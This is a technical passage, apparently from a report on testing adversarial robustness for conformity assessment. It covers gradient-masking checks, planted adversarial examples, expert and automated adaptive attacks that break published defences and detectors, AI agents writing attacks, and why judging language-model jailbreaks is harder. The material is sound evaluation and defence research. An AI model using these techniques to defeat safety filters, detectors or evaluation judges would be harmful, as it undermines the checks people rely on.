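The indicators can probably also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of APGD on six well-regarded models, five of them from RobustBench. With no limit on the change, the attacks failed on two to five out of ten images for the RobustBench models, and on all ten for the other. Pintor and colleagues call all these evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for the RobustBench models. Hardly any CIFAR-10 entry has since lost more than 0.4 points to a better attack, so the failures may have more to do with how APGD behaves without a limit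 than with its results at 8/255. A warning is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the error in the reported figure.

### Planting an adversarial example

Most of these checks look for signs of a particular fault. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, ask more directly whether the attack can find an adversarial example that is certain to exist. For each test image, the procedure is:

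1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
2. Draw random points well inside the allowed set, and one or more on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the inner points and the original image one label and the edge points another, without a single mistake. If this is impossible, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every edge point is now an adversarial example.

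The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many queries. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the planted examples were too easy to find.

The test flagged 11 of 13 published defences whose original evaluations were too weak. Nobody had broken two of those defences before. One had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to measure it scored only 0.04 on the test. A setting in the evaluation code had allowed part of the network to keep changing during the attack. Fixing the setting and running the attack for 75 steps instead of 20 raised its score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy to 1% or less.

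The other newly broken defence included a detector, so it needs a second version of the test, in which the attack has to find a planted example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the ordinary version by luck, but it should not pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

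Two weak evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack was set up to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this because the new classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search found more than 75% of the planted examples, so a pass meant very little.

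The difficulty of the test matters because a weak attack can pass an easy one. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks on one defence, which left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. When the researchers made the planted examples harder to find, the two weaker attacks began to miss them, while the best one still found them all. They recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds. In a conformity test, a supplier could relax the test until a poor attack passes, so the report should always include the random search score.

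Zhang and colleagues later ran the test on the original evaluation of a newer defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", and got a score of just 60%. Their own first attack had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The defence's creator found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. They now save the finished adversarial examples and check them with a separate program, which is a sensible practice for any robustness test.

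For the sign classifier, the tester plants examples around 200 of the 627 survivors. The new classifiers have only two labels, so the tester can't use AutoAttack's DLR loss and substitutes the CW loss. The attack finds 196 of the 200 planted examples, a score of 0.98, while random search finds 22. The 2% miss rate can help in judging how strongly the failed attacks suggest robustness. But planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones, and the result doesn't cover the DLR loss.

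### Masking that passes the checks

All these checks test for known causes of failure. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network and, according to its creators, shows none of the five symptoms. Popovic and colleagues trained it on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it at ε = 4/255. Under ordinary PGD it kept 60.60% accuracy, compared with 50.94% for the same network without the noise. When they averaged the gradient over 25 samples, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without the noise, so the noise had made the network less robust. They recommend adding this averaging to the checks, but note that some masking may still go unnoticed.

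An attack may need repairing more than once. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each image in dozens of random steps. Its original evaluation used an approximate gradient that later work found to be flawed. *ADBM* (2024) also criticises two improved attacks, because one still did not compute the full gradient and the other used too few steps or random samples. Using AutoAttack instead does not solve the problem, since *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that it succeeded less often than PGD with averaged gradients against defences of this kind.

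Newer tools automate some of the screening. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes software that checks for masking before the compute-heavy attacks begin, and reports that the software was right in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure does not show how many masked models the software misses, which an assessor would also want to know.

Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can remove known faults but cannot show that a program has none. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could pass everything on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't meet every item. The sign classifier's clean record makes zero slopes, a stuck search or discarded successes unlikely explanations for the 627 survivors, but the attack could still have failed for a reason that nobody has described yet.

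## Expert adaptive attacks and repeatable automated procedures

So far, the 627 surviving sign images have faced only attacks written by people who hadn't seen the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and restricted only by the threat model. If the supplier later changes the defence, an attack counts as adaptive only if it takes the new version into account. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a model's last run on test data. Each gives a reliable result only if the developers haven't already used it to tune the model.

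### How an expert builds an attack

The expert begins by reading the defence's description and source code to find out what stops the standard attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues describe their attacks on 13 defences, including the attack ideas that failed. They wrote a loss that gradient steps could follow, chose a method for optimising it, and revised the attack using what they learned from failed attempts.

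The source code can matter more than the explanation in the paper. One of the 13 defences took the exponential of its scores and then the logarithm of the result. The two operations cancel mathematically, but they made the computed gradients unstable, and deleting them was enough to break the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend that an attack use a consistent loss, meaning that a higher loss always makes a stronger attack. Many of the original evaluations used a loss that an attacker could have maximised without fooling the model. They also recommend keeping the attack as close as possible to plain gradient steps, because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed.

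Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, show how to write such a loss for a classifier with a detector. Suppose the detector outputs a number D(x), which is positive if the image looks adversarial. An attack on the classifier alone ignores D, so Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one classifier with an extra label for "adversarial":

- For each ordinary label i, the score stays z_i(x).
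- For the extra label, the score is (D(x) + 1) · max z_i(x).

Suppose the ordinary scores are 5, 3 and 1. If D is 0.4, the extra label scores 7 and wins, so the system rejects the image. If D is −0.4, the extra label scores 3, and the ordinary label with a score of 5 wins. An attack that makes the merged classifier choose a wrong ordinary label has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. Against one detector for handwritten digits, this attack succeeded every time, with changes that averaged 2.31 in ℓ2 size, compared with 2.05 without the detector.

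### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them. Against tailored attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much weaker than believed even against a strong attack that ignored the detector.

One of these detectors, which reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of the images made by simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then trained it on images from their own, stronger attack. Their best version caught 81% of those images but also wrongly flagged 28% of normal ones. An attack tailored to the detector evaded it completely, with changes too small to see. Keeping the detector's parameters secret would not have helped much. In a test on digits, up to 98% of the adversarial examples still worked when the attacker had only a substitute detector trained on different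 data.

Another detector runs the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 96% of the digits altered by simple attacks, with fewer than 1% false alarms. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a merged classifier like the one above. It still caught 60% of their images, so an expert who stopped there would have reported a fairly good detector. The detector measured variation in the probabilities instead of the raw scores, so the measure ranged over several orders of magnitude and no fixed weighting in the loss worked. They then dropped the merged classifier and succeeded with a different loss.

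Experts also have to work out why a defence seems to succeed. For example, one statistical detector could tell altered digits from normal ones because the border pixels of normal digit images are almost always zero, and standard attacks change them slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. On colour photographs, the detector found no difference between altered and normal images.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

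By 2020, the creators of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences that had appeared at leading conferences and illustrated different ideas, and found them all much weaker than reported. They contacted the creators of every defence, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked. The table shows the results for two of the defences on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞.

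| Defence | Measure | Original test | Expert's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Robust accuracy | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Adversarial examples detected | 71.4% | 0% |

In k-winners-take-all, each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the loss around single images, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at any one point did not show how the loss changed over the wider area. So they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This took about four million passes through the network per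 image, roughly 400 times as many as AutoAttack uses on an image that survives.

The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and rejects it if the scores change in an unusual way. Standard attacks are easy to catch like this, because PGD makes the network abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change end up so close to the boundary that a little noise flips the label. The expert needs an adversarial example whose scores look ordinary. Tramèr and colleagues picked a normal image of another class, x_t, and minimised the squared distance between the two sets of scores:

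‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. Averaging the same loss over the noise reduced detection to zero. The defence's creators had also averaged over the noise, but with the standard loss, and the detector still caught most of their adversarial examples.

So an adaptive attack in a supplier's file is not enough to show that the defence is robust. These 13 studies had been peer reviewed, and most of the researchers had tried to break their own defences. Defences have continued to fail since then. Talluri cites 2025 work that again broke diffusion-based defences, even those that took a majority vote over several runs. Adversarial training still holds up, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models and does not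 carry over to other threat models.

### An expert attacks the sign classifier

The tester now gives an expert nine working days and the sign classifier's source code, weights and design documents. During a failed attack, the expert records both parts of the margin: the correct label's score, which should fall, and the chosen wrong label's score, which should rise. At most pixels, the slope of the correct label's score is about ten times as steep as that of the wrong label's score. The sign function keeps only the direction of the combined slope, so nearly every step goes into lowering the correct label's score. The search ends at the edge of the allowed set, with the correct label's score low and the wrong label's score even lower.

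Talluri's review calls this problem imbalanced gradients and cites an attack designed for it that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The earlier checks on the sign classifier could easily miss the problem because the gradients are correct and the test with planted adversarial examples replaced the network's last layer, where the imbalance arises.

The expert's attack only raises the wrong label's score for the first 50 steps, then switches to the full margin. It finds adversarial examples for 56 of the 627 images, which leaves 571, below the pass mark of 600, and lowers measured robust accuracy to 57.1%.

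A separate program confirms all 56 labels and distances. None of the 56 is among the 520 images the verifier certified. An overlap would have meant a bug in the program or the verifier. Such bugs are possible, and Talluri also cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Another 51 images have neither a proof nor an adversarial example.

### The same result twice, or the right result

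A second laboratory might have hired an expert who never looked at the two scores separately. That laboratory would have reported 627 survivors and passed the classifier.

A serious objection to using expert attacks in a conformity test is that the result depends on the expert's skill. A supplier should not fail because the laboratory had an unusually skilled expert that month, or pass by choosing a laboratory with a weak one. With a fixed procedure, suppliers can run the test themselves before submitting a product, buyers can compare two products, and an auditor can check whether the laboratory followed the procedure. A fixed procedure may also lose little accuracy on conventional models. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the automated search described below improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 percentage points.

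But a repeatable procedure can produce the same wrong result every time, and attackers don't have to follow it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and write that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Suppliers can also tune a design to a fixed suite such as AutoAttack's four attacks, and they have more reason to do so when passing is worth money. Even without that incentive, the inner-layer detector worked well only against the simple attacks its creators had in mind. Talluri lists the reliability of fixed suites as an open dispute in the field because new attacks can change leaderboard rankings.

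The conflict is smaller for a failed test than for a passed one. The second laboratory can check the 56 images in seconds, even if it would never have thought of the expert's attack, but it can't check a pass this way. To make passes comparable, laboratories have to standardise the search. They can do this in three main ways without going back to a fixed list of attacks.

### Searching over attack components

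Experts reuse many of the same tricks. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, turned these tricks into a library and wrote a program that searches for the best combination. The library has three parts:

- eight basic attacks with their settings, including the number of steps, repeats and averaging over randomness
- changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with that of a smooth stand-in
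- loss functions, with or without a target label

The program first looks for changes to the network that help a standard attack. Then it tries 64 attack settings on 100 images, keeps the best quarter of the settings, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack is left. It looks for the next attack using only the images on which the first one failed, and stops after three attacks. An adversarial example counts only if it also fools the original, unchanged network.

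Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. On ten of them, the program lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, and on the other 14 the two performed about equally. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for four of the models.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Search with a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
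| Adversarial training with extra images | 59.53 | 59.51 | – |
| Adversarial training with random rotation of the input | 49.53 | 41.99 | – |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, ε = 4/255 | 64.91 | 63.56 | 17.70 |
| A classifier with a detector | 77.64 | 39.54 | 26.87 |

The results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation below 0.2 across three runs, which is good enough for most conformity tests. But the last column shows that repeatable estimates of robust accuracy can still be far too high. For the k-winners-take-all model, the larger budget allowed each attack 30 seconds per image instead of at most 3, and robust accuracy fell by 46 points. Two laboratories using the smaller budget would probably have agreed on about 64%. For the classifier with a detector, the larger budget allowed eight attacks in sequence instead of three, and the result was better than the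 31.6% that the defence's creators had reached with their own adaptive attack and black-box attacks.

The program did slightly worse than other experts. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced another k-winners-take-all network to 0.16% accuracy with an attack that estimates gradients from queries. When Yao and colleagues removed this attack from the library, the program found a different one that reduced accuracy to 2.31%. Tramèr and colleagues had also reduced a defence with a detector to 0%. The program reduced it to 3.07% with an old and rather weak form of PGD, which an expert might well have dismissed without trying. The weakness helped because the detector looked for overconfident predictions, which this attack didn't produce.

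The program can only combine what is in its library, and Yao and colleagues expect people to keep inventing new kinds of attack. It would find the imbalance in the sign classifier only if somebody had already added a loss to the library that treats the two scores separately. It is also designed for an attacker who knows the implementation but not the training data, while the sign claim covers an attacker who knows both. A standard could require a particular version of the library and update it every year, which would at least make it harder to tune a model to the test than it is with four attacks.

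### AI agents that write attacks

AI agents can write new code for each defence, so they aren't limited to a fixed library of attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could break defences by themselves. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image defences with public code and got 51 implementations from 46 papers to run. They added 24 tidier versions of known defences from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and must return altered images. They count a defence as broken if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy.

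The agent worked in four steps so that the researchers could see where it got stuck. The numbers are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the benchmark.

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with many steps and break the defence | 11 |

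Most of the failures came from ordinary programming problems. No model successfully attacked any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. In one defence, the custom gradient was the sum of the input pixels, so the agent had a nonzero gradient that didn't help the attack. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right repair. Finding that repair is an expert's main task in an adaptive attack, so these early agents had automated the work of preparing an attack more than the work of diagnosing why it fails.

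Newer models did better within months. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Current agents are much more capable than these 2025 models, so the figures are best read as a minimum. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since written attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and describes this result as a lower bound on what agents can do.

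Agents are also cheap to run. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. A laboratory could run an agent on a classifier dozens of times for less than it would pay an expert for an hour's work.

That would also help with repeatability, a weak point of agents. Two runs of the same agent can try different attacks, and a company that hosts a model may change or withdraw it. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark for the security of AI agents, found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A standard that named a single model would miss many attacks, so it makes more sense to require several models, with a fixed number of runs and a fixed budget for each. The laboratory should also keep every attack program an agent writes. Another laboratory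 can then rerun the programs exactly, even if it can't reproduce how the agent came up with them.

### Grading expert work by effort

Security laboratories faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, experts try to break smart cards, firewalls and other products, and no script covers everything they might try. Evaluators therefore grade each successful attack by the effort it needed. They give points for five factors and add them up. The scheme's evaluation method, which is also the standard ISO/IEC 18045, calls this grade the attack potential.

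| Factor | Points | Attack on the sign classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months | Nine working days | 2 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Design documents under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
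| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | A copy on the expert's own computer | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | One ordinary graphics processor | 0 |

The total is 11 points, so the attack needs Enhanced-Basic potential, which covers 10 to 13 points. Attacks that score up to 9 need only Basic potential, while those from 14 to 19 need Moderate, those from 20 to 24 need High, and those above 24 need more than High. On this attack alone, the sign classifier resists attackers with Basic potential but not those with Enhanced-Basic potential. If the evaluator knows an easier attack, the grade depends on that attack instead.

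The method also determines how thoroughly an evaluator should search. If a product has to resist attackers of a certain potential, the evaluator searches for attacks within their reach and may set aside those that require a higher potential. Two laboratories can still disagree, but they consider the same kind of attacker and have to justify each score.

Some of the factors don't fit machine learning models very well. Under the sign claim, the attacker has full knowledge from the start, so counting points for obtaining it seems wrong. Without those 3 points the total is 8, and the classifier no longer resists even Basic attackers. The time score depends on who did the work. A slower expert who needed five weeks would have raised the total from 11 to 16, making the same classifier look more secure. Once the attack program is public, anyone can run it in an afternoon, and the total drops to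 0. AI agents make the expertise score doubtful too. If a layman with an agent can do what took an expert nine days, the attack requires far less attack potential than the table indicates.

A grade of this kind also supports a different claim from the supplier's, because "Resists attackers with Basic potential" is about people and their resources. The 56 new adversarial examples refute the supplier's claim however much work it took to find them.

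For the sign classifier, it seems best to adopt the stated effort but not the total. The laboratory would run AutoAttack and an automated search with fixed settings, then give one or more experts full access to the code, a minimum number of days and any AI agents they want to use. The first two results should be nearly the same in any laboratory, but the expert's result will vary, so the test file should list every idea the expert tried and why it failed, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Readers can then judge whether the expert spent the time on several different ideas or on only one.

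### Why language models are harder to test

An adversarial image is easy to check because everyone agrees on the correct label and can measure the change to the image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models have neither advantage. The attacker usually wants a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition. Any input may also be allowed, so no bound like ε limits the search or gives a basis for comparing two attacks.

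Testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that such judges are less reliable than people and that attackers can fool them too. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

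The search for adversarial inputs is also less reliable on language models than on image classifiers. Automated attacks find worse failures than people do on image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues found that people still did better on language models, though newer results with AI agents may be changing that. The attacker's skill therefore matters even more for language models, and passing a fixed suite of attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images.

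For a conformity test, the biggest problem is that a failure may no longer be repeatable. The second laboratory could confirm the 56 sign images in seconds, but it might disagree about whether a language model's answer was harmful. It might also get a different answer, because companies often update hosted models without saying so. For others to be able to check the result, the supplier would have to keep an unchanged copy of the tested version, including its filters, and agree with the laboratory in advance on what counts as harmful and who decides.

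## Measuring adversarial distances and extreme-value scores such as CLEVER

The expert's attack refuted the claim at ε = 4/255, but it doesn't show how far each sign image is from an error. The supplier needs to know this before repairing the classifier, which needs much less improvement on an image that fails at 3.9/255 than on one that fails at 0.5/255. An attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example gives only an upper bound on this distance, because a nearer one may exist. Scores such as CLEVER are meant to estimate a lower bound without running an attack.

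### DeepFool and the nearest straight boundary

The distance to an error has an exact formula if the classifier is linear. Under ℓ2, it is the score divided by the length of the gradient, or 0.25 for the earlier classifier s = 3x₁ − x₂ at (0.4, 0.4). Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the same formula to neural networks, one step at a time:

1. Treat every label's score as a linear function around the current point.
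2. For each wrong label, divide its gap to the correct label's score by the length of that gap's gradient. This would be the distance to the boundary if the boundary were straight.
3. Step to the nearest of these straight boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new point.

DeepFool finally makes the whole change 2% larger, so that it ends up past the boundary and not exactly on it.

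DeepFool can overestimate the distance to a curved boundary. Suppose the score is s = 1 − x₁ − 4x₂² and the input is (0, 0.1), where the score is 0.96. The slopes there are −1 and −0.8, so the estimated distance is 0.96/√1.64, or 0.75. A step of that length leads to (0.59, 0.57), where the score is −0.88. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops. But the label changes 0.47 along the same line, and the nearest adversarial example, in a different direction, is 0.39 away.

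Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool may miss the smallest change but believed its results came close to it. On a large image classifier, its changes were about 25 times smaller than those of FGSM. A year later, Carlini and Wagner reported an average distance of 0.17 for their own attack on their CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool.

### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

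Carlini and Wagner's attack combines the size of the change and the remaining distance to an error in one sum. In its ℓ2 version, it minimises:

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, m(x + δ))

Here δ is the change, and m is the amount by which the wrong label's score falls short of the highest other score. The constant c sets the weight of the shortfall relative to the size of the change.

On the linear classifier, with c = 0.1, the sum is smallest for a change of length 0.16. The score is still 0.3 there, so the attack fails. With c = 0.16, the minimum lies on the boundary, at the exact distance of 0.25. Neural networks have no such formula for c. On digit images, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes, because the early steps moved toward the quickest error regardless of distance.

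Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each. That is about 400,000 passes through the network per image and wrong label, roughly 40 times what AutoAttack uses on an image that survives. For 70% of the images, the smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best the same attack found with any c, and for 98% it was within 30%. These percentages don't show how close the attack came to the true minimum. The attack can also start from several random points near the image to reduce the risk of getting stuck.

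### FAB and FMN

FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, continues searching after it has found an error. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary near the current point as straight. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes the next step as a weighted mix of two points on this straight boundary, the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original image. DeepFool uses only the first, so its search has no bias towards the original image.

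In the curved example, the label changes along DeepFool's line at a distance of 0.47 from the input. The straight approximation at that place passes within 0.394 of the input, close to the true minimum of 0.387. The second point, which is the approximation's nearest point to the input, already gets the wrong label. FAB gives this point a weight of at most 10% because the approximation is accurate only near the current point. Whenever FAB finds an error, it also moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues from there.

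Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, adapt PGD to the same purpose. Their attack, FMN, takes ordinary projected gradient steps but adjusts its own ε after each one:

- Until it finds an error, it sets ε to the straight-line estimate of the distance to the boundary.
- While the current point has a wrong label, it lowers ε by a small percentage.
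- If the correct label returns, it raises ε by a small percentage.

The percentages shrink during the run, so ε settles close to the distance to the boundary. FMN works under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *HO-FMN* (2024) adds an automatic search for the attack's settings and lets the first steps move without limit.

One run of a distance attack gives the robust accuracy at every ε, while PGD needs a separate run for each. In the FAB study, testing 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five values of ε took 31,900 seconds with PGD and 12,093 seconds with FAB, both with 100 restarts. This makes distance attacks a fast way to draw the full curve of accuracy against ε that a test file should contain.

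### How far the found distances are from the truth

An exact verifier can determine how much an attack overestimates the distance, but only on small networks. On the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified, PGD missed an adversarial example for about 3% of digits at ε = 0.3 and almost 10% at ε = 0.4. Each figure is a miss rate at a single limit and doesn't show how much a distance attack would overestimate each distance.

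On larger networks, a tester can compare attacks, since an attack's error is at least the difference between its result and the smallest known distance. These differences are often small on undefended networks. In the FAB study, the average ℓ2 distances for an undefended digit classifier were 1.13 for DeepFool, 1.01 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.00 for FAB. The results were very different for a digit classifier trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples.

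| Attack | Average ℓ2 distance found | Accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 2 | Accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 4.95 | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 64.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 restarts | – | 57.8% | 64.7% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 1.12 | 0.2% | 81.3% |

DeepFool's average was more than four times too large. Judged by DeepFool alone, this model seemed to resist ℓ2 changes of size 2 on nine digits out of ten, when it resisted them on almost none. Under ℓ∞, however, PGD broke about 17 percentage points more of the digits than FAB did. It therefore makes sense to run several attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image.

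Another problem with the averages in the table is that they cover only the images on which the attack succeeded. The Carlini–Wagner attack left 46.8% of the digits correctly classified at an ℓ2 limit of 3. If it had succeeded on every digit, its average would have been above 2, so the reported 1.76 must omit many hard digits. A median avoids this problem if the tester counts each failed attack as an infinite distance.

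For the sign classifier, the tester runs FAB and FMN under ℓ∞ and keeps the smallest distance any attack found for each image. The 50 images misclassified without an attack get a distance of zero. The median distance is 5.1/255. The verifier has certified 520 of the 1,000 images at 4/255, so the true median lies between 4/255 and 5.1/255. Neither attack finds an adversarial example within 4/255 for any of the 571 images that survived the expert's attack, so the measured robust accuracy stays at 57.1%.

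### A lower bound from the steepest slope

If the correct label leads by some margin, and that margin can shrink only at a limited rate as the input changes, then a small enough change cannot eliminate it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) based CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) on this argument in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

Write g(x) for the predicted label's score minus the score of some other label. The Lipschitz constant L of g is the most that g can change per unit of distance. The score needs L only within some radius R of the image, which makes it a local Lipschitz constant. For any change δ of size up to R:

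g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖

The other label cannot overtake the predicted one as long as the right-hand side is positive, so:

adversarial distance ≥ the smaller of g(x)/L and R

This holds for one wrong label. The smallest result over all wrong labels is a lower bound for any error.

L is the largest gradient norm of g within the radius. For ℓ2 distances, the norm is the ordinary length of the gradient, and for ℓ∞ distances, it is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Weng and colleagues also prove the bound for ReLU networks, a common type whose slopes can change abruptly.

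On the linear classifier, the bound is 0.8/4, which equals the exact ℓ∞ distance of 0.2. The classifier with the bend, s = 3x₁ − x₂ + 20 · max(0, 0.15 − x₁), has the same true distance. With R = 0.3, the allowed range includes points where x₁ is below 0.15. The slopes there are −17 and −1, so L is 18 and the bound drops to 0.8/18, or 0.044. With R = 0.25, the range stops at the bend and the bound is 0.2 again. Both bounds are correct, but the one for the larger radius is less than a quarter of the true distance.

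### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

Nobody can check the gradient at every point around an image with 3,072 values. CLEVER therefore estimates L from a sample. Weng and colleagues used these settings:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within R = 5 of the image and record the largest gradient norm among them.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
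4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as L.

The largest norm in the sample would usually be too small, because the steepest point is unlikely to be in it. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. If the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family is the one with a finite upper end, which suits a gradient norm that cannot grow without limit. Its distribution function is:

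G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

Here a is the upper end, b sets the spread and k the shape. The fit estimates all three, and CLEVER uses a.

The full procedure takes 512,000 gradients for each image and wrong label, or about a million passes through the network. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score. On a single graphics card, one batch took between 2.9 and 8.9 seconds on their three ImageNet models, so 50 batches took about seven minutes on the slowest. An older method, which estimates L from the slopes between pairs of points, worked poorly on these kinds of networks. For a small CIFAR-10 network, it gave an average ℓ2 score of 2.63 for the least likely label, although an attack had reached that label at a distance of 0.84.

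### A score above a known adversarial example

The tester computes an ℓ2 score for one of the sign images and one wrong label. The correct label leads the wrong one by 2.0, and the largest gradient norm in the sample is 4.6. The fitted distribution has an upper end of 5.0, so the score is 2.0/5.0, or 0.40. Dividing by the largest sampled norm instead would have given 0.43.

The tester then runs the Carlini–Wagner attack, which finds a misclassified image at a distance of 0.31. A true lower bound of 0.40 would have ruled this out, so the CLEVER score was only an estimate. The margin fell from 2.0 to zero over a distance of 0.31, an average slope of about 6.5. The gradient norm must be at least that large somewhere on the straight line between the two images, but it was not close to that value at any of the 512,000 sampled points.

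One reason is that nearly all the volume of a 3,072-dimensional ball is close to its surface. If the tester draws points uniformly within a radius of 5, practically all of them are more than 4.95 from the image. The chance that any one point lies within 0.31 is about 1 in 10^3710. The tester therefore measures slopes around very noisy versions of the sign, while the attack moved through the region close to the original. A radius just above the distance of interest would be better, although a random sample could still miss a small steep region.

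A good fit does not rule out this error. Weng and colleagues tested whether the batch maxima were consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution and found no significant deviation for 93% to 100% of the images, depending on the network. But a steep region that no sample reached does not affect the maxima, so the fitted curve can match them well even if its upper end is far too low. Weng and colleagues also prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only a finite number of values, one for each region where the network is linear. If the steepest region is tiny, every sample may miss it, and the estimate then depends entirely on the other regions.

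### How the scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues computed scores for 11 networks and compared them with attacks that succeeded on every image. The table shows some of the average ℓ2 results.

| Network | Wrong label | Carlini–Wagner distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| Seven-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.372 | 0.146 |
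| Seven-layer network with bounded ReLU, digits | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| Network with one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Second most likely | 0.262 | 0.599 |

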